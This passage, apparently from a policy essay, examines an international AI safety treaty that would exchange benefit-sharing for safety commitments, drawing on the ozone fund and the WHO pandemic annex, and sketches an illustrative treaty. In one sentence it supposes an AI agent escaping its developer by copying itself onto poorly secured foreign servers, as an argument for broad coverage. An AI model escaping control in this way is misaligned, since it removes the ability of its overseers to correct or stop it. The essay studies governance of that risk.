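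The fund itself would be harder to copy, because it pays for compliance, whereas the G77 wants money for development. A country without a frontier developer would spend little on complying with frontier-risk provisions. Suppose it needed an office of ten people to report incidents and check data centres, at $1 million a year including equipment. Offices in all 92 states that the UN counts as particularly vulnerable would cost $92 million a year, about 3 per cent of a $3 billion AI fund. The United States might agree to pay for those offices, but the other 97 per cent of the fund would need a different justification.

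Scale is another difficulty. An AI fund of $3 billion a year would spend more in two years than donors have pledged to the ozone fund since 1991.

Cheating was also easier to detect under the ozone treaty. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that somebody was producing a banned CFC. They traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. An AI training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, so states would have to rely much more on inspectors and one another's reports.

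### The pandemic agreement: benefits left for later

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left its central bargain to an annex. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return they would receive some of the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies developed. The agreement already sets a target for participating manufacturers to make 20 per cent of their production available to the WHO in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The annex has to turn that target into duties that particular companies accept.

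Governments missed their first deadline of May 2026 for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex and gave themselves another year. After another round of talks in November, they reaffirmed their aim of finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). They cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is final (WHO, 2026), so it is still not binding on any country eighteen months after its adoption.

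The main dispute is over when a company's duties begin. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares two proposed models. The African Group wants countries to keep control of their samples and raw data, and users to accept binding duties early. The European Union prefers to build on existing laboratories and databases, with more flexible access. Both models include binding contracts, but more than 80 states want standard contracts that tie benefits to access from the start. The European Union fears that these would slow research and burden small companies.

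The EU's chief negotiator has criticised this as a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Algeria, speaking for the African Group, was sharper, rejecting "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). An African negotiator could use the same phrase about an AI treaty that put safety in the main text and benefits in an annex.

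James Love, director of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, doubts that developing countries have much to trade. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), he points out that companies can often get a pathogen or its sequence from another source, so a country gains little by withholding its own. He would enforce benefit-sharing when governments authorise and buy the finished products, because their leverage is more reliable then. Pakistan disagrees, arguing that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it.

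Love's argument seems the stronger of the two, and it applies even better to AI. Companies can find text in most large languages on the open web, but they cannot legally sell a service in Nigeria if Nigeria forbids it.

The African Group's insistence on the annex has a clear advantage, because if governments had opened the agreement for signature without it, rich countries could have had the rules they wanted on surveillance and preparedness while benefit-sharing waited indefinitely. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, reports that some delegations also see no reason to hurry when so much is at stake. But a two-year delay would do more harm in AI, because the models would change in the meantime. Negotiators of an AI convention should finish both protocols before opening either for signature, and leave only technical details for later conferences.

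### What can the Global South offer?

The most obvious offer is near-universal coverage of safety rules. If 150 states refused to host an unlicensed training run, a developer avoiding the rules would have few places to go. Wide coverage would also help after an accident, because an AI agent that escaped its developer could copy itself onto badly protected servers in any country, and somebody there would have to find it and shut it down.

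Only a few countries could now sell this coverage for much. India, the Gulf states, Malaysia and Brazil have large data centres or could soon build them, while a promise from Chad not to train a frontier model is worth almost nothing. Such promises will be worth more if training keeps getting cheaper, so the frontier states might save money by buying them early, as the ozone donors did with China and India. But governments rarely pay in advance for a problem they do not yet have.

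The value of legitimacy is harder to estimate. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argues that excluding developing countries could cause discontent among influential groups in rich countries, some of which have large immigrant communities. This probably matters to the French and Canadian governments, but much less to an American administration that rejects global governance of AI. The G77's votes are the more practical form of legitimacy, but they help only with opening treaty talks.

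Markets are probably the best asset. Sam Altman said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India. If each paid $5 a month, the total would be $6 billion a year, twice the cost of a $3 billion fund. Most pay nothing today, so that figure reflects revenue companies hope to earn more than revenue they would lose. But companies are competing hard for these users, and a government can set conditions on sales without anyone else's consent.

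A group of developing countries could run such a club themselves by licensing only those AI companies that report incidents, publish test results in local languages and charge affordable prices. This would cover access and safety in one agreement, and the United States would not have to ratify anything. But Washington might retaliate with tariffs, and licensing would not stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model. The group would also need India, which has been moving closer to the United States.

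Hosting data centres gives a few countries real power. The United Arab Emirates has money and cheap energy, and it could allow inspectors into American-built facilities on its territory. Most other governments are competing to attract data centres with tax breaks and cheap land. A host that imposed conditions alone could lose the investment to a neighbour, so the G77 can use its sites as leverage only if its members stop undercutting one another.

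Minerals give Global South states less leverage over AI than they appear to. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines roughly three-quarters of the world's cobalt, and prices more than doubled in 2025 after it restricted exports. But cobalt is used mainly in batteries, so a shortage would hurt carmakers before it hurt AI laboratories. China, a frontier AI state, could make the most useful mineral threat because it produces nearly all of the world's gallium, which is used in some specialised chips. Congo signed a minerals partnership with the United States in December 2025, which makes it unlikely to join a boycott over an AI treaty.

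### Why would frontier states pay?

The ozone donors paid because refrigerators in China and India could harm people in Europe and America. A frontier state might pay for AI safety abroad for the same reason, if it believed another country's insecure servers, stolen chips or uncontrolled models threatened its own citizens. This argument supports spending on incident response, testing and computer security, but it is much weaker for AI tutors. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly treat capacity-building as a way to give more countries usable evaluation tools and methods.

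Commercial interest could cover some of the rest. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes a suggestion by Dennis and colleagues that benefit-sharing may appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the global market. For example, American cloud credits for African universities would train future customers of American companies. Rivalry with China adds a political motive. But both motives give a donor more reason to make bilateral gifts, which win it gratitude and contracts, than to pay into a UN fund, where its money is mixed with its rival's.

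Several scholars nevertheless propose offering states benefits in exchange for joining. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists benefit-sharing among the incentives that could attract states without frontier AI to a safety treaty. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) goes further, proposing that states develop advanced AI together in a single organisation, which would distribute the benefits among its members. It argues that states would have good reasons to join even without access to the internal research, because they would gain economically and be safer.

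That resembles the nuclear bargain and has the same weakness. The consortium would release its results only after verifying that they were safe, so whoever controlled the verification could delay the benefits indefinitely. The United States and China would also have to stop competing before the consortium could become the main developer, and if they were willing to do that, a treaty would already be fairly easy.

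The access-for-safety exchange seems to have drawn little published criticism, but Chesterman gives a general reason to expect it to fail. He argues that those with power over AI may have little incentive to use that power for a common end, and that major changes in global institutions usually require a crisis. He writes that when governments discussed AI at the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future, there was "no appetite and even less money" for ambitious institutions.

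Chesterman is probably right about a large fund for the next few years. He also cites the Montreal Protocol as a case of swift action and calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. A serious AI incident could change what governments are willing to pay for, as the discovery of the ozone hole did in the 1980s. Developing countries would gain most from that change if they already had a draft treaty with a modest cost.

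### An illustration: one agreement worked through

In one possible arrangement, which no government has proposed, Kenya and Brazil would lead the drafting. Kenya helped found the US-launched network of AI safety institutes, and Brazil has signed up to China's WAICO, so neither the United States nor China could easily dismiss the pair as its rival's agents. India would draft the technical rules on shared computing. Singapore would provide the chair, as it did for the end of the law of the sea negotiations in 1982 and for the high seas treaty of 2023.

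In late 2027, after the UN's review of the Global Digital Compact, Kenya and Brazil propose a General Assembly resolution that only requests options. A year later they propose a mandate for a framework convention and two protocols. A committee of all member states meets alternately in Nairobi and New York. It seeks consensus but can adopt a text by a two-thirds vote if that fails.

The access protocol opens with a funding clause: "Each Party listed in Annex A shall pay its assessed share of $1 billion into the Fund every three years." At the UN's usual rates, the United States would owe about $73 million a year and China about $67 million. The fund would receive about $333 million a year and would first pay for safety offices in the 92 most vulnerable states, at the $1 million each assumed above. About $241 million would remain for computing time, training and language data, or $2.6 million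 per state. This is far less than the G77 wants, but nearly three times the annual new money that donors have just promised the ozone fund.

The safety protocol opens with incident reporting: "Each Party shall report to the Secretariat, within 72 hours of learning of it, any serious loss of control over an AI system in its territory." A state with a frontier developer would have to require the developer to report such incidents to the government. Barbados would receive a warning if a model it used had caused an incident elsewhere. Developing countries would get two extra years to comply, and would have to run a reporting office only if the fund paid for it.

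A final clause links the protocols. Both take effect once 60 states, including the United States or China, have ratified the two together. Requiring only one of these powers prevents either from blocking the treaty alone.

The agreement is most likely to fail on this last condition. Suppose the committee adopts the text in 2031 and most of the G77 and Europe ratify it within two years, but the US Senate does not vote. China then hesitates, because it would have to disclose its companies' accidents while American companies kept theirs secret. Sixty states have ratified, but the fund cannot open, and African finance ministers start asking why a dispute between two rich powers is holding up their money.

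Kenya and Brazil would then have to either keep the link and wait, as the African Group has done over the pandemic annex, or persuade the parties to drop the condition and open the fund without American or Chinese contributions. The fund would then have about $193 million a year. The reporting duty would also take effect, but it would not cover incidents inside American and Chinese laboratories. To recover some of that information, the parties could refuse to license AI services from any company that did not report its incidents to them directly.
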